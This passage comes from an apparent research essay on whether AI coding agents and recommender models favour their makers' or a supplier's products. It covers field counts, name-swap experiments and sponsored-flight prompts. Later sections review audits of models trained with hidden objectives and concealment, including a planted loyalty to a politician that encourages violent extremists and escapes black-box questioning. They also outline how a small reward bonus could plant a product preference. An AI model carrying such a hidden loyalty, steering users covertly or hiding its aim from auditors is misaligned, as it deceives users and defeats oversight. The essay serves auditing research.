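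Models developed outside China also show a home-country bias. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), Noels, Bied and colleagues asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in six languages. They found refusals or selective omissions in models from all three regions, mostly on subjects that matter to each developer's domestic audience. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues compared how positively 19 models described 3,991 political figures. The models differed by region, but the American models also differed significantly from one another in how they treated progressive values. Comparing American models with Chinese models as groups averages over those differences, and CAISI's American group included models from only two developers.

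### What a matched control can remove

Comparing a model with controls cancels influences that all the models share. In VIBench, these include an ecosystem's general popularity, good public documentation and prompts that happen to mention a product. They cancel only on average, because models absorb them to different degrees. Grok chose Google in 18.9% of its single answers, while Mistral's model did so in 33.7%. If Grok had been the only control, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have scored about +4.9 pp instead of −4.5 pp. The published confidence intervals account for variation between prompts and between runs, but not for the choice of these three controls.

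Controls can't remove innocent differences tied to who owns a model. Google's developers know Google's products, and a Chinese developer probably trains on more Chinese text, including text that censors have already filtered. Pan and Xu partly addressed this problem by using less sensitive questions to compare a model with itself on subjects where the principal has little at stake. The same idea could work for databases. If a model differed from the controls in its choice of database but chose the same payment and email services, a general difference in training would be a less likely explanation. Models' choices could also be compared before and after a product changes owner, as when OpenAI bought Statsig and Anthropic bought Bun, because the product's popularity need not change on the day of the sale.

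The subtraction could also hide the effect of a supplier's bonus. If one supplier sold environments tilted towards Alder to several developers, including those whose models serve as controls, all their models would choose Alder more often and the difference between them would stay near zero. VIBench wouldn't detect the tilt in any case, because it scores a model only on its owner's ecosystem. Alder belongs to none of the five ecosystems, so it would be classed as an independent service.

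## Which suppliers commercial coding agents pick

VIBench tested models on small Python files that researchers had designed for the test. In ordinary use, a developer opens a project in a commercial agent and asks it to add payments or a database. Two companies, Amplifying and Armature, have recorded which products agents choose for such requests when nobody names one. Both also sell advice to the companies whose products they count, so their figures call for some caution.

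### Open questions in small projects

In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, a study for Amplifying, Ong and Vikati (2026) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They wrote 100 requests, with five wordings for each of 20 categories, such as "add user authentication" or "i need a database, what should i use". They gave Claude Code these requests across four new projects: a web application built with Next.js, a Python service, an application that runs in the browser and a command-line tool. Each request ran three times with each of three Claude models, always from a clean copy of the project. Of the 2,430 responses, 2,073 contained a clear main choice. In more than half of the others, Claude Code asked a question or requested permission first.

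A few products dominated their categories. Stripe accounted for 91% of the payment picks, and GitHub Actions for 94% of those for automated testing and release. The picks depended more on the project than on the wording of the prompt. Vercel got every deployment pick in the two JavaScript web projects, but Railway got 82% in the Python one. Another instance of Claude Code extracted the choices from the responses, and a check of 50 suggested that it got about 85% right, so gaps of a few points mean little.

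Ong (2026), in *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, gave 60 requests in 12 categories to Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, and to OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3. Each agent produced 735 responses across five projects, and together these yielded 1,452 usable picks. A manual review corrected 224 of the automatic labels, about 15%. The two agents had the same most frequent pick in 7 of the 12 categories, and in 6 of those it was code they wrote themselves.

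Coding agents have become more likely to write their own code instead of using a supplier's product. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, from July 2026, repeats the February requests with Claude Fable 5. Custom code made up 21.4% of its 761 picks, compared with 11% for Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model in the series. But 53 of Fable 5's 163 custom solutions named a product that could replace them later. In one, the agent wrote its own login system because the service Supabase needs an account that only a person can open. A preference for Alder might therefore appear only as a comment recommending it for later, which a count of installed products would miss.

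Armature's study is larger and adds a third agent, Cursor. Pinggy's *What AI Coding Agents Pick When You Let Them Choose Your Stack* (2026) reports that the study covered 16,893 sessions and used 1,163 versions of the requests, written as if by users ranging from beginners to engineers at large companies. The agents had to write and run the code. One Gemini model played the developer and gave follow-up instructions, and another decided which product the agent had chosen. All three agents chose the same product in only 42% of cases.

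Armature and Amplifying count database picks differently. In Armature's data, Neon, which hosts the open-source database PostgreSQL, got 66% of the database picks. It got none in the Fable 5 study, because Amplifying counted PostgreSQL as the choice and treated the host as something to decide at deployment. Alder also sells hosting, so Armature's method could show a preference for Alder that Amplifying's would miss.

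### What the two companies sell

Amplifying sells tool makers a service that measures how often agents choose their product and recommends changes. As quoted by Pinggy, Armature "sells growth services to dev tools" and describes its research as part of its work on influencing agents' choices. Both companies gain customers if tool makers believe that agents' choices matter, vary between agents and can be changed.

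This is a good reason to discount what they say about influence. The Fable 5 study concludes that tool makers can still get agents to choose their brand through better documentation and easier set-up, but it includes no experiment that changed the documentation and measured the effect. The counts are more trustworthy, since neither company has an obvious interest in making Statsig or Bun look favoured, although a large gap between agents is good publicity for both companies. Amplifying lets readers look up the answers behind its Codex comparison and repeatedly states that the figures don't reveal a cause. It also published a comparison of OpenAI-linked tools that found almost no gap. Armature's totals are harder to assess because it published 5,292 sessions, about 31% of those it ran, and Pinggy's account doesn't explain how Armature chose them.

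### The Statsig and Bun gaps

Ong included two categories because OpenAI had bought a product in one and Anthropic had bought a product in the other. OpenAI bought Statsig, which lets developers switch features on for some users and compare variants. It paid $1.1 billion, according to Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026), a slide version of the study. In December 2025, Anthropic bought Bun, which runs JavaScript programs and competes with the older Node.js.

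Each agent chose its own company's product much more often than the other agent chose that product. The table includes rough 95% confidence intervals, calculated with the Wilson method, which works for small samples and counts of zero. The last column counts each combination of wording and project once, which leaves 25 combinations for Statsig and 10 for Bun.

| Product (owner) | Agent | Picks | Interval, every answer counted | Interval, repeats not counted |
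|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statsig (OpenAI) | Codex | 20 of 75 (27%) | 18–38% | 13–46% |
| Statsig (OpenAI) | Claude Code | 0 of 75 (0%) | 0–5% | 0–13% |
| Bun (Anthropic) | Claude Code | 19 of 30 (63%) | 46–78% | 34–85% |
| Bun (Anthropic) | Codex | 4 of 30 (13%) | 5–30% | 3–44% |

The last column reflects the uncertainty better. In the February study, Claude Code chose the same tool in all three runs of a request 73% of the time, so the second and third runs add little information. Without them, the gap between the agents is between 8 and 46 percentage points for Statsig and between 7 and 74 for Bun. Luck in individual runs therefore probably doesn't explain either gap, but the size of both is very uncertain.

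The intervals don't account for the choice of wordings, and each category had only five. Amplifying's *bun*, a page of results from the February study, shows how much one wording can matter. Bun also installs software packages, and it got exactly 20% of the package manager picks from each of the three Claude models in both web projects. That is 3 answers out of 15 every time, which is what would happen if one wording always led to Bun and the other four never did. One of the requests in the runtime category asked whether there was "something faster than what we have", which suits a product known for its speed. Both agents got the same wording, but Claude Code's answers focused mainly on speed and Codex's mainly on compatibility.

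### How much brands vary with no known planting

Claude Code and Codex also differ widely on products that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI owns, which makes the ownership gaps less striking. Claude Code chose Twilio for text messages and notifications in 59% of answers and Codex in 25%, a gap of 34 points, which is larger than the gap for Statsig. In a later test of Python tools, Claude Code chose the type checker mypy 80% of the time and Codex 49%. Codex chose Cloudflare Workers for running code close to users in 49% of answers and Claude Code in 9%. The Cloudflare comparison is less clean because Amplifying reports that OpenAI's app-building agent Dots publishes through a platform that Cloudflare powers. Bun's gap of 50 points is the largest in Ong's study and needs more explanation.

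Models from the same developer also pick different products. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 both have training data up to January 2026. Amplifying compared their most frequent picks on 248 requests and found that the picks matched 95% of the time on whether to build something or use an existing product, but only 80% of the time on the exact tool. When asked which feature-flag service to use, Fable 5 chose PostHog in all nine answers, while Opus 4.8 chose PostHog five times, LaunchDarkly three times and Statsig once.

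Some of that 20% disagreement must be chance, because each model's favourite comes from only three runs. If every request had one favourite tool that came up 90% of the time, three runs would agree 73% of the time, as they did in February. Two sets of three runs from the same model would then have different winners on about 5% of requests. That figure could be 15% or more if the uncertainty is concentrated in fewer requests. The real difference in brands between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is therefore probably smaller than the headline figures. Comparing two sets of runs from the same model would show how much smaller.

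Some models from the same developer differ too sharply in their picks for chance to be a good explanation. Latent Space's *Frontier AEO tracker* (2026) tested seven combinations of model and agent software on buyers' questions, each phrased six ways. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, had different favourites in 33 of 121 categories. When asked for a service that runs untrusted code safely, Sol chose Modal all six times and Astra chose E2B all six times. Nobody has suggested that Modal or E2B planted these preferences. If a product went from no picks to all of them after a model update, an auditor would have reason to investigate, but not yet to suspect a supplier.

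### Training text, documentation and the company's own habits

Knowing about a product is not enough to explain the gaps. Claude Code mentioned Statsig in 21 of its 75 answers but never put it first. Codex mentioned it in 31 and chose it in 20. In the 55 answers where Codex did not choose Statsig, it mentioned it 11 times, or 20%, slightly less often than Claude Code's 28%. Ong points out that each agent was far more likely than the other to pick its own company's product after mentioning it. But Claude models often mention a product without choosing it. In the Fable 5 study, the model mentioned SendGrid in 55% of answers about email and never chose it.

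What training text says about a product could matter more than how often the product appears in it. Ong writes in *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack* that training data is the biggest influence on these choices, and that newer models favour newer tools because developers now write about them. The evidence for the second point is weaker than it looks. To connect the Next.js project to a database, Sonnet 4.5 chose the older tool Prisma 79% of the time, Opus 4.5 chose it 40% of the time and Opus 4.6 never did. But Amplifying lists August 2025 as the end of the training data for all three models, so the date of the text can't explain the drop from 79% to zero. The cause must be the mix of text or later training.

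Differences in how often the agents check documentation could explain both ownership gaps more simply. According to Pinggy, Codex searched the web in 94% of Armature's sessions and Claude Code in about 30%. The answers Ong published fit this difference. When Codex recommended Statsig, it cited Statsig's own documentation and a notice that the product had joined Vercel's marketplace. When it recommended keeping Node.js, it cited Vercel's statement that support for Bun was still in beta. Claude Code cited no pages in either case and described Bun as the fastest option. Checking current documentation could thus have helped Statsig and hurt Bun without any training reward for either choice. Such details also seemed to matter in Armature's sessions, where agents regularly chose Postmark over Mailgun after reading that Mailgun's free plan kept data for only one day. Running both agents with web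 search switched off would test this explanation. If Codex still preferred Statsig, the preference would have to come from the model or its instructions.

System prompts are an unlikely source of the difference, since Ong examined extracted prompts for both agents and found no product recommendations. Preinstalled software doesn't explain the Bun gap either. OpenAI's cloud workspace for Codex includes Bun, which should have made Codex choose it more often. However, Ong ran Codex from the command line for the comparison, so that workspace may not have affected its choices.

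Anthropic's own use of Bun probably explains the model's preference for it at least as well as ownership does. RedMonk's *What Bun Can Tell Us About AI, Open Source and Anthropic* (2026) lists Anthropic among the AI companies where Bun had found users, and Willison also describes Bun as having a core role before the purchase. Companies tend to buy tools that their engineers already like. Anthropic's engineers may also have used Bun in training material, just as Google's may have used Google's cloud for Gemini, and the model would then have learned to choose it. In that case, the engineers' liking for Bun would have led to both the purchase and the model's preference, and the model might have favoured Bun just as much without the purchase.

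Deliberate training would also produce the gaps, and none of these studies can rule it out. But later results don't fit a simple policy of promoting OpenAI's own products. In Latent Space's September 2026 data, GPT-5.6 Sol preferred LaunchDarkly for feature flags and GPT-6 Astra preferred ConfigCat, not Statsig. Asked to recommend a chat model, Astra put Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 first in five of six answers, and it put Claude Opus 5 first equally often for coding. In Armature's study, however, Codex picked OpenAI's Realtime API for voice agents, while Claude Code picked Twilio and Cursor picked Vapi. Latent Space asked about purchases in general, without a project to work on, so its questions could have missed a preference that appears only when Codex edits code.

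### What data from before and after a purchase would add

A single comparison made after the purchase can't separate a new preference from an old one. Four measurements could: each agent's rate of choosing the product, before and after the sale. The quantity of interest is

(change in the owner's agent) − (change in the other agent)

Suppose Claude Code had chosen Bun in 55% of answers before December 2025 and Codex in 10%. Claude Code's rate would have risen by 8 points since then and Codex's by 3, so at most about 5 points of the 50-point gap between them would be linked to the change of owner. If Claude Code had started at 15%, the figure would be 45 points, and Anthropic would need to explain the increase. No published study gives the earlier rates for the runtime question. Researchers could still collect them while the developers keep older models available, because a model released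 before the sale doesn't change afterwards. They would have to turn off web search so that current pages didn't affect the older model's answers.

The nearest existing data concern Bun as a package manager. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, released before Anthropic bought Bun, and Opus 4.6, released afterward, each chose it 20% of the time. Fable 5, whose training data extends past the purchase, chose the rival pnpm in 87% of answers for the Next.js project, so it chose Bun in at most 13%. In Latent Space's data, both Claude models put pnpm first every time. A deliberately trained preference for the name Bun would presumably have appeared here too. These figures therefore make a general preference for Bun unlikely, but they don't rule out one limited to runtimes.

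Opus 4.6's training text ended four months before Anthropic bought Bun, so the model can't have learned from it who the owner would be. But after the purchase, a grader could still have rewarded the model for choosing Bun, because a reward works even if the model doesn't know the reason for it.

OpenAI announced on 19 March 2026 that it would buy Astral, which makes the Python tools Ruff, which checks and formats code, and uv, which installs packages. The purchase allows a better test of whether OpenAI's coding agent favours its maker's products. *The Tools OpenAI Agreed to Buy* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) reports on 630 responses collected at about that time. Ruff made up 45% of Codex's picks and 49% of Claude Code's, and uv made up 28% of each. These figures are useful as a baseline for later models. Their similarity isn't evidence that OpenAI avoids favouring its own products, because it had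 presumably trained GPT-5.3 before it had any reason to favour Astral's.

Ruff will be of little use in that comparison because the agents already chose it in all 90 answers about checking code, so its share can't rise. Astral's newer type checker, ty, is the better product to watch, since neither agent chose it in 90 answers. If later versions of Codex adopted ty much faster than Claude Code did, OpenAI's ownership of Astral would be a plausible reason. But Codex might favor ty without being rewarded for choosing it. OpenAI has said that it will use Astral's tools and engineers to improve Codex, which might give Codex more practice with ty. Only the training records could show whether Codex also got a higher reward for choosing ty.

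## Experiments that swap the name and keep the content

The field data on Codex and Claude Code can't separate the effect of a product's name from the effects of its price, documentation or fit with the project. An experimenter can isolate the name's effect by giving an agent the same options twice with only the names swapped. If the choice changes, the name caused the change. This shows how much a name affects a model's choice and what it takes to outweigh that effect. It doesn't show whether anyone planted the preference, which could also have come from ordinary text about the product in the model's training data.

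### Exchanging the labels

Suppose an agent has to choose between two hosted databases with the same price, storage and reliability. Listing X and listing Y describe them in slightly different words. The experimenter presents X as Alder and Y as Birch, then exchanges the names, and repeats both versions in the opposite order, because models often favour whatever comes first. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

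| Shown first | Shown second | Agent picks Alder |
|---|---|---|
| X as Alder | Y as Birch | 80% |
| Y as Birch | X as Alder | 60% |
| Y as Alder | X as Birch | 70% |
| X as Birch | Y as Alder | 50% |

On average, the agent picks Alder 65% of the time. Each name appears once with each listing in each position, so the effects of wording and order cancel out, and the 15 percentage points above an even split come from the name. Across the same trials, the agent picks the first option 60% of the time and listing X 55% of the time. An experimenter who ran only the top row would have estimated the name's effect at 30 points, twice its real size.

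*Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) applies this design to items that agents retrieved for users' requests. It pairs an item from a source the agent tended to favour with one from a source it tended to avoid, and shows the source only in the item's web address. Both items must meet exactly the same requirements, because if each missed a different one, the agent could have a good reason to prefer either.

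### When the rival is better

AI models can choose a product for its familiar brand name when nothing else differs. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. All ten had the same price, ingredients, rating and number of reviews. The models picked the real brand in all 670 trials, compared with the 10% expected from random choice.

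A score of 100% doesn't measure how strong the preference is. With Chinese prompts, the sunscreen brand EltaMD appeared in at most 20% of the models' own lists of the top five brands but still won every time. A brand may win just because it is the only name the model recognises. The gap would probably be smaller between two real companies such as Alder and Birch.

The models' preference for real brands mostly disappeared when an invented brand had an advantage. Chu and Hou improved the invented brand's rating, price, reviews or ingredients one at a time. The invented brand won about 5% of the time with no advantage, and 64–80% of the time with the smallest improvement they tested, about a tenth of a star for ratings. They put the break-even point at 0.075 stars, but this is a linear interpolation between two measurements. When the invented brand had clearly better specifications overall,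 the models chose the real one only 3% of the time.

The models differed greatly, which these averages don't show. With the smallest rating advantage, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 83% with Gemini, but only 22% with Claude. Even with larger rating advantages, it never won more than 42.5% of the time with Claude. As far as anyone knows, Claude's preference against the invented brand is an ordinary one, and it persisted even when that brand was rated higher. Claude did choose the invented brand in most trials where it was better overall. Only 21 choices across all models went against the better specifications, so even if Claude made all of them, they would be about 9% of its trials.

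In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents sets of options in which one was slightly better than the rest, then added a flattering detail to one of the worse options. When they attributed a product that missed one of the shopper's requirements to an invented premium brand, the share of correct choices fell by 5.5 to 10 percentage points across four models. Claims of high sales reduced it by about 19 to 29 points. When the task was to pick the best research paper, adding a prestigious affiliation to a weaker one cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 95% to 57% and GPT-4o's from 94% to 84%.

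Here too, a wider gap in quality removed the effect. Among job applicants who met two of three criteria, an endorsement from an authority lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 11.5 points. When the endorsed applicant met only one criterion, accuracy stayed at about 99%. The smaller effects in this benchmark may partly be noise, because Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy in the recruitment tests ranged from 56.5% to 91% even before any details were added. The details also differ from a pure name swap because they give the agent information. For example, a paper from a strong laboratory may well be better on average.

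Combining a swap with a difference in quality can measure how strongly an agent prefers a name. The experimenter improves Birch step by step until the agent picks it as often as Alder. If Birch needs a rating 0.3 stars higher, the agent's preference for the name Alder is equivalent to 0.3 stars. This could help an auditor because a planted preference might be stronger than an ordinary one. In the earlier calculation with GRPO, a bonus of 0.02 taught the agent to choose Alder even though applications on Alder failed twice as often as those on Birch. A preference learned that way would persist despite a quality difference that usually outweighs familiarity with the name.

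But it might not, because if all the databases had worked equally well during training, the agent might have learned only to break ties in Alder's favour. A slightly better Birch would then win as easily as the invented skincare brands did. Claude's results show that a preference can also be hard to overturn when nobody is known to have planted it. None of these studies planted a preference for comparison. An unusually high exchange rate would be a reason to look further, particularly if the rate for the same name were much lower in other models.

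### Tools with unfamiliar names

Names matter less when a model knows little about them. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, tested seven models on ten groups of five interchangeable online services, such as five weather services, that an agent can call as tools. Each group came with 100 requests that any of its services could handle. Every request ran five times, with a different service at the top of the list each time. They measured bias as

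bias = ½ × sum over the five services of |service's share − 20%|

If one of five services gets 60% of the picks and the others get 10% each, the bias is 0.4, because 40% of the picks would have to move to make the shares equal. The maximum with five services is 0.8. The average bias ranged from 0.25 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.37 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Applying the same formula to positions in the list gave 0.50 for DeepSeek, so its picks depended more on a service's position than on which service it was.

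To find the cause, the team tested Gemini and GPT-3.5, changing the names and descriptions separately. Shuffling or scrambling the names had smaller and less consistent effects than changing the descriptions. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular services shifted about a third of Gemini's picks. This is consistent with the skincare results, because CeraVe is a household name and most of these services are not. A small database company's description in a tool list may therefore matter more than its reputation, and an auditor who swaps only the names could miss most of the preference. However, the measured features, including how closely a description matched the request, explained less than 40% of the variation in picks.

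Most of the larger models favoured the same services. A common cause such as similar training text could explain this, although training environments sold to several developers could produce the same pattern.

Blankenstein and colleagues also shifted a model's preference using text instead of rewards. They trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text filled with one service's documentation. The service's share of the model's choices rose from 0.6% to 12.2% after a third of the training and reached 12.8% at the end. Heavy exposure led the model to choose a service it had almost never chosen before, but still less often than the 20% an equal split would give.

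Exposure of this kind could make a later reward more effective, because a reward can reinforce only choices that appear among the attempts. If the agent chose the service in 0.6% of attempts, fewer than 5% of groups of eight attempts would include it, compared with about two thirds at 12.8%. A supplier promoting an obscure product could first fill its training environments with the product's documentation and then add a small bonus for choosing it. Nobody seems to have tested the two steps together.

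The team's remedy is to have a small model list the services that can do the job and then choose among them at random. The small model almost never listed an unsuitable service, though it left out about 11% of the suitable ones. In principle, this would remove a planted preference as well as an ordinary one, if the small model doesn't share it. The remedy makes sense only when the options are interchangeable, which databases rarely are.

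### News outlets and political leaning

An agent that prefers certain news outlets can influence what people read about politics even if everything it writes is accurate. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models from OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, most of them small and open. The researchers wrote pairs of news stories with the same content, attributed them to different outlets and asked the models which story better met journalistic standards. The models, especially the larger ones, consistently preferred some outlets to others.

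The team then used real articles about 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same news. For each event, the models chose one of three articles, with the outlets' names hidden, shown or swapped. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. The models chose right-leaning articles less often based on content alone, and the names widened the gap. They chose right-leaning articles more often when those articles appeared under a left-leaning or centrist name.

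This preference may reflect the outlets' reputations more than their politics. The prompt specified journalistic standards. In the team's set, the left-leaning outlets include the Associated Press and the right-leaning outlets include Breitbart News. A model that had learned which outlets are known for careful reporting would show much the same pattern. Separating the two explanations would require comparing left-leaning and right-leaning outlets with similar reputations for accuracy.

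Khan and colleagues did not establish where the preferences come from. They searched ten large text collections for documents that mention both an outlet and "journalistic standards", and found that the counts don't explain the rankings. Fox News had high counts but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had low counts but ranked high. Later training evidently plays a part. DeepSeek trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning from its own model. In the story test, the rates at which this version chose different outlets had a standard deviation of 4 points, compared with 19 for Meta's version.

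Models with strong preferences ranked the outlets in similar orders, which the team tentatively attributes to shared web text. Auditors could compare a model's ranking with the others and investigate any sharp difference. If the difference always favoured one party's outlets, a planted preference would be one possible explanation. DeepSeek's version of Llama shows that ordinary training can also produce such a difference. A preference planted in the same direction as the shared one would be much harder to find.

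The shared preference also matters for grading, because a model that grades research tasks will presumably score agents higher if they cite the outlets it prefers.

An auditor can't find these preferences just by asking about them. When asked to compare outlets directly, models often gave rankings that differed from those implied by their choices of stories. The form of the name matters too. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% of the time under its handle on X. A test of a habit like Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's posts would therefore need to vary both the author and the form of the author's name.

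One version of the prompt told the models not to be swayed by preconceived notions about news sources and to focus on the quality of the article. Their choices changed little, and some models shifted further towards left-leaning and centrist outlets.

### Sponsorship written into the prompt

Instructions work much better against a preference that itself comes from instructions. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models act as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt encouraged but did not require them to favour sponsoring airlines. The sponsored flight cost about twice as much as the alternative. Wu and colleagues chose the sponsors at random in every trial, so, as in a name swap, an airline's reputation couldn't explain the results.

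Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. The models recommended the expensive flight more often to customers who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%). When a customer asked to book a particular airline that was not a sponsor, GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored flight 88% of the time and usually didn't disclose the sponsorship.

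Many models favoured the customer more when the system prompt also told them to act only in the customer's interest, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended the sponsored flight more often than before, in many cases over 90% of the time.

A request from the customer worked far better. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments with ten open models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They added one of four requests, each at most 30 tokens long, to the customer's message.

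| Customer's request | Sponsored flight, ten open models | Sponsored flight, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

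The table probably matters less than the paper's title suggests. The most effective request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, which rules out a sponsored flight at twice the price. That rule alone was nearly as effective in the open models, and Maier and colleagues didn't test a table without it. The starting rates are also uncertain. For the same 1,000 replies from the open models, the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on which of three models judged them. But with the request for a table, the rate was below 2% with all three judges.

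A preference placed in the prompt may be unusually easy to override. It is one instruction among several, and the customer's request is more specific and mentions price, on which the sponsored flight is clearly worse. The sponsor also changes from one trial to the next, so the model has no lasting preference for it. When a preference comes from training, there is no sponsorship instruction for the customer to override. The preference could affect which databases the agent thinks of, what it writes about them in a table, and which ones it considers acceptable. An agent trained to favour Alder might produce a neat comparison that leaves Birch out.

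The available evidence is consistent with this but doesn't settle the question. Khan and colleagues' instruction largely failed to counter preferences that presumably came from training. Blankenstein and colleagues found that rewording the system prompt changed which services the models favoured but didn't remove the bias. In Tang and colleagues' shopping test, a warning about misleading details partly worked. Claims of high sales lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 19.5 points without the warning and by 8.5 points with it.

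These instructions mostly asked for fairness, though, while the most successful request about flights gave the model a rule for choosing. Zhang and colleagues found that rules also work better against ordinary preferences when they told coding models to keep the service already in the program. When Khan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 Nano to prioritise price among Amazon sellers, it picked the cheapest 70% of the time, up from 48%. So the flight requests may have succeeded because of what they asked for, rather than because the preference was in the prompt.

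None of these studies used the same request to compare a model given a preference in its prompt with a model trained to have that preference. Researchers could prompt one copy of an open model to favour Alder, train another to do so with a reward, and adjust both until they chose Alder equally often. They would then give both copies the same requests, including one for a neutral table with no rule about price. The experiment should also include jobs like the restaurant-booking application, where the user never mentions databases, because users who don't know that the agent is making a choice won't ask for a comparison.

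## Audits of models with a known hidden loyalty

Name swaps and field counts can show that a model favours something, but researchers can't tell how often these tests miss a planted preference unless they already know which models have one. To measure this, one team trains a model to have a hidden aim, a second team tries to discover the aim without being told, and the first team checks the second team's answer. The first team usually trains the model on examples or descriptions of the unwanted behaviour, and often also trains it not to admit to that behaviour.

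### Four teams and one model

Anthropic ran the best-known exercise of this kind in 2025. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a model whose hidden aim was to do whatever it expected reward models to score highly, even if users would not want it. Its training texts described 52 invented flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate where it doesn't belong. Training rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of these flaws, but it also exploited the other five, so it had learned a general aim and not only the behaviors that training rewarded.

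Four teams audited the model. Three could inspect the model itself and a representative sample of its training data, much as a developer could before a release, while the fourth could only send it messages. Only the first three identified its aim. They all found the small set of training texts that described the invented flaws, some by using sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into "features" that each tend to respond to a particular kind of content. Strong questioning also got the model to reveal useful information. The fastest team used sparse autoencoders, but the researchers later worked out that a simple search for texts with related meanings would have been enough.

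The four teams differed in size and background, so their results can't show how much each kind of access helped. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the training data also made the task easier than it might be in practice, because it described the flaws explicitly. A grader that adds 0.02 for choosing Alder would not produce a document explaining that it does so.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. At first, an automated questioner could get it to state its aim. After the model was trained to conceal this aim, the disclosure rate over 100 conversations fell to nearly zero, even when the questioner had been given the secret. Having the model write the user's next message also failed, as did having it continue a third-person text about "the assistant". On Anthropic's original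 model, these two methods had revealed something in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively.

The replication found one internal feature that became active when the model exploited a flaw, for example by adding a needless decimal place or recommending a film. The feature also responds to chemistry and machine learning, so an auditor might not have understood what it meant. The team didn't run a blind audit to test this.

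### A loyalty to one politician

The aim in those two studies favoured nobody in particular, but Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, gave models a loyalty to one politician, whom they call A. The models were three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters). If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help A, the models encouraged the act, even when it was violent. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. In 200 new conversations that met the conditions, each model showed the loyalty about 70% of the time.

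The researchers then varied how much the auditor knew. They used five fixed questioning techniques, such as asking the model outright or writing the first words of its answer for it. Each technique had ten prompts, each run three times, giving 30 answers per technique and 150 per model at each level of knowledge. An answer counted as a detection only if it revealed the loyalty to A specifically, including when the loyalty activates and what the model then does. A person checked every answer the judging model flagged.

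| What the auditor knew | 1.5B | 7B | 32B | Best single technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That models can have hidden aims | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| That models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The conditions, but not the politician | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The politician, but not the conditions | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% | 17% |
| Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 33% |

The 17% is 5 answers out of 30, with a 95% interval of 7% to 34%, so the study can't establish which technique or model size is easiest to audit. The zeros are more precise, because with no detections in 150 answers, the true rate for these prompts is probably below about 2.5%.

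The standard for a detection was strict, and a persistent human auditor might have followed up on a partial answer. Lamerton and Roger also ran 20 conversations per model and level with Petri, an automated tool that makes up scenarios and adapts the conversation to the replies. But it did no better without the politician's name, and the loyal behaviour never appeared. When Petri had both the name and the conditions, the behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of conversations. However, the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, with no planted loyalty, gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of such conversations. A weak model may go along with an extremist whichever politician the extremist supports.

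An audit therefore needs a control with other politicians' names. Lamerton and Roger questioned the 7-billion-parameter model about A and about four other politicians, with 50 answers for each. They detected the loyalty in 18% of answers about A and in 4% to 8% of answers about the others. A difference of nine answers to four could be chance in a single comparison, though the rate for A was higher than the rate for each of the other politicians. Their test with ready-made conversations is more convincing. In 100 conversations where an extremist supported one of eight other politicians, the same model never encouraged the user. The model was therefore responding to A and not to extremism in general.

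The choice of control names matters because a loyalty can spill over to similar people. In a version of the model that had seen no counterexamples in training, the judge found the behaviour in 19 of 100 conversations about other politicians. It was most common for politicians who resembled A, occurring in 9 of 17 conversations about one of them. If a preference for Alder also spilled over to similar databases, comparing Alder only with its closest rival would understate the preference. A bonus under GRPO may cause less spillover, since training makes working attempts that use Birch less likely whenever it rewards those that use Alder.

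### Reading the training data

Lamerton and Roger learned more from the training data than from questioning the models. They mixed the loyalty conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions, took 100 random conversations from each mixture, and had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how concerning each one was on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Share of loyalty conversations | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, from the loyalty set |
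|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

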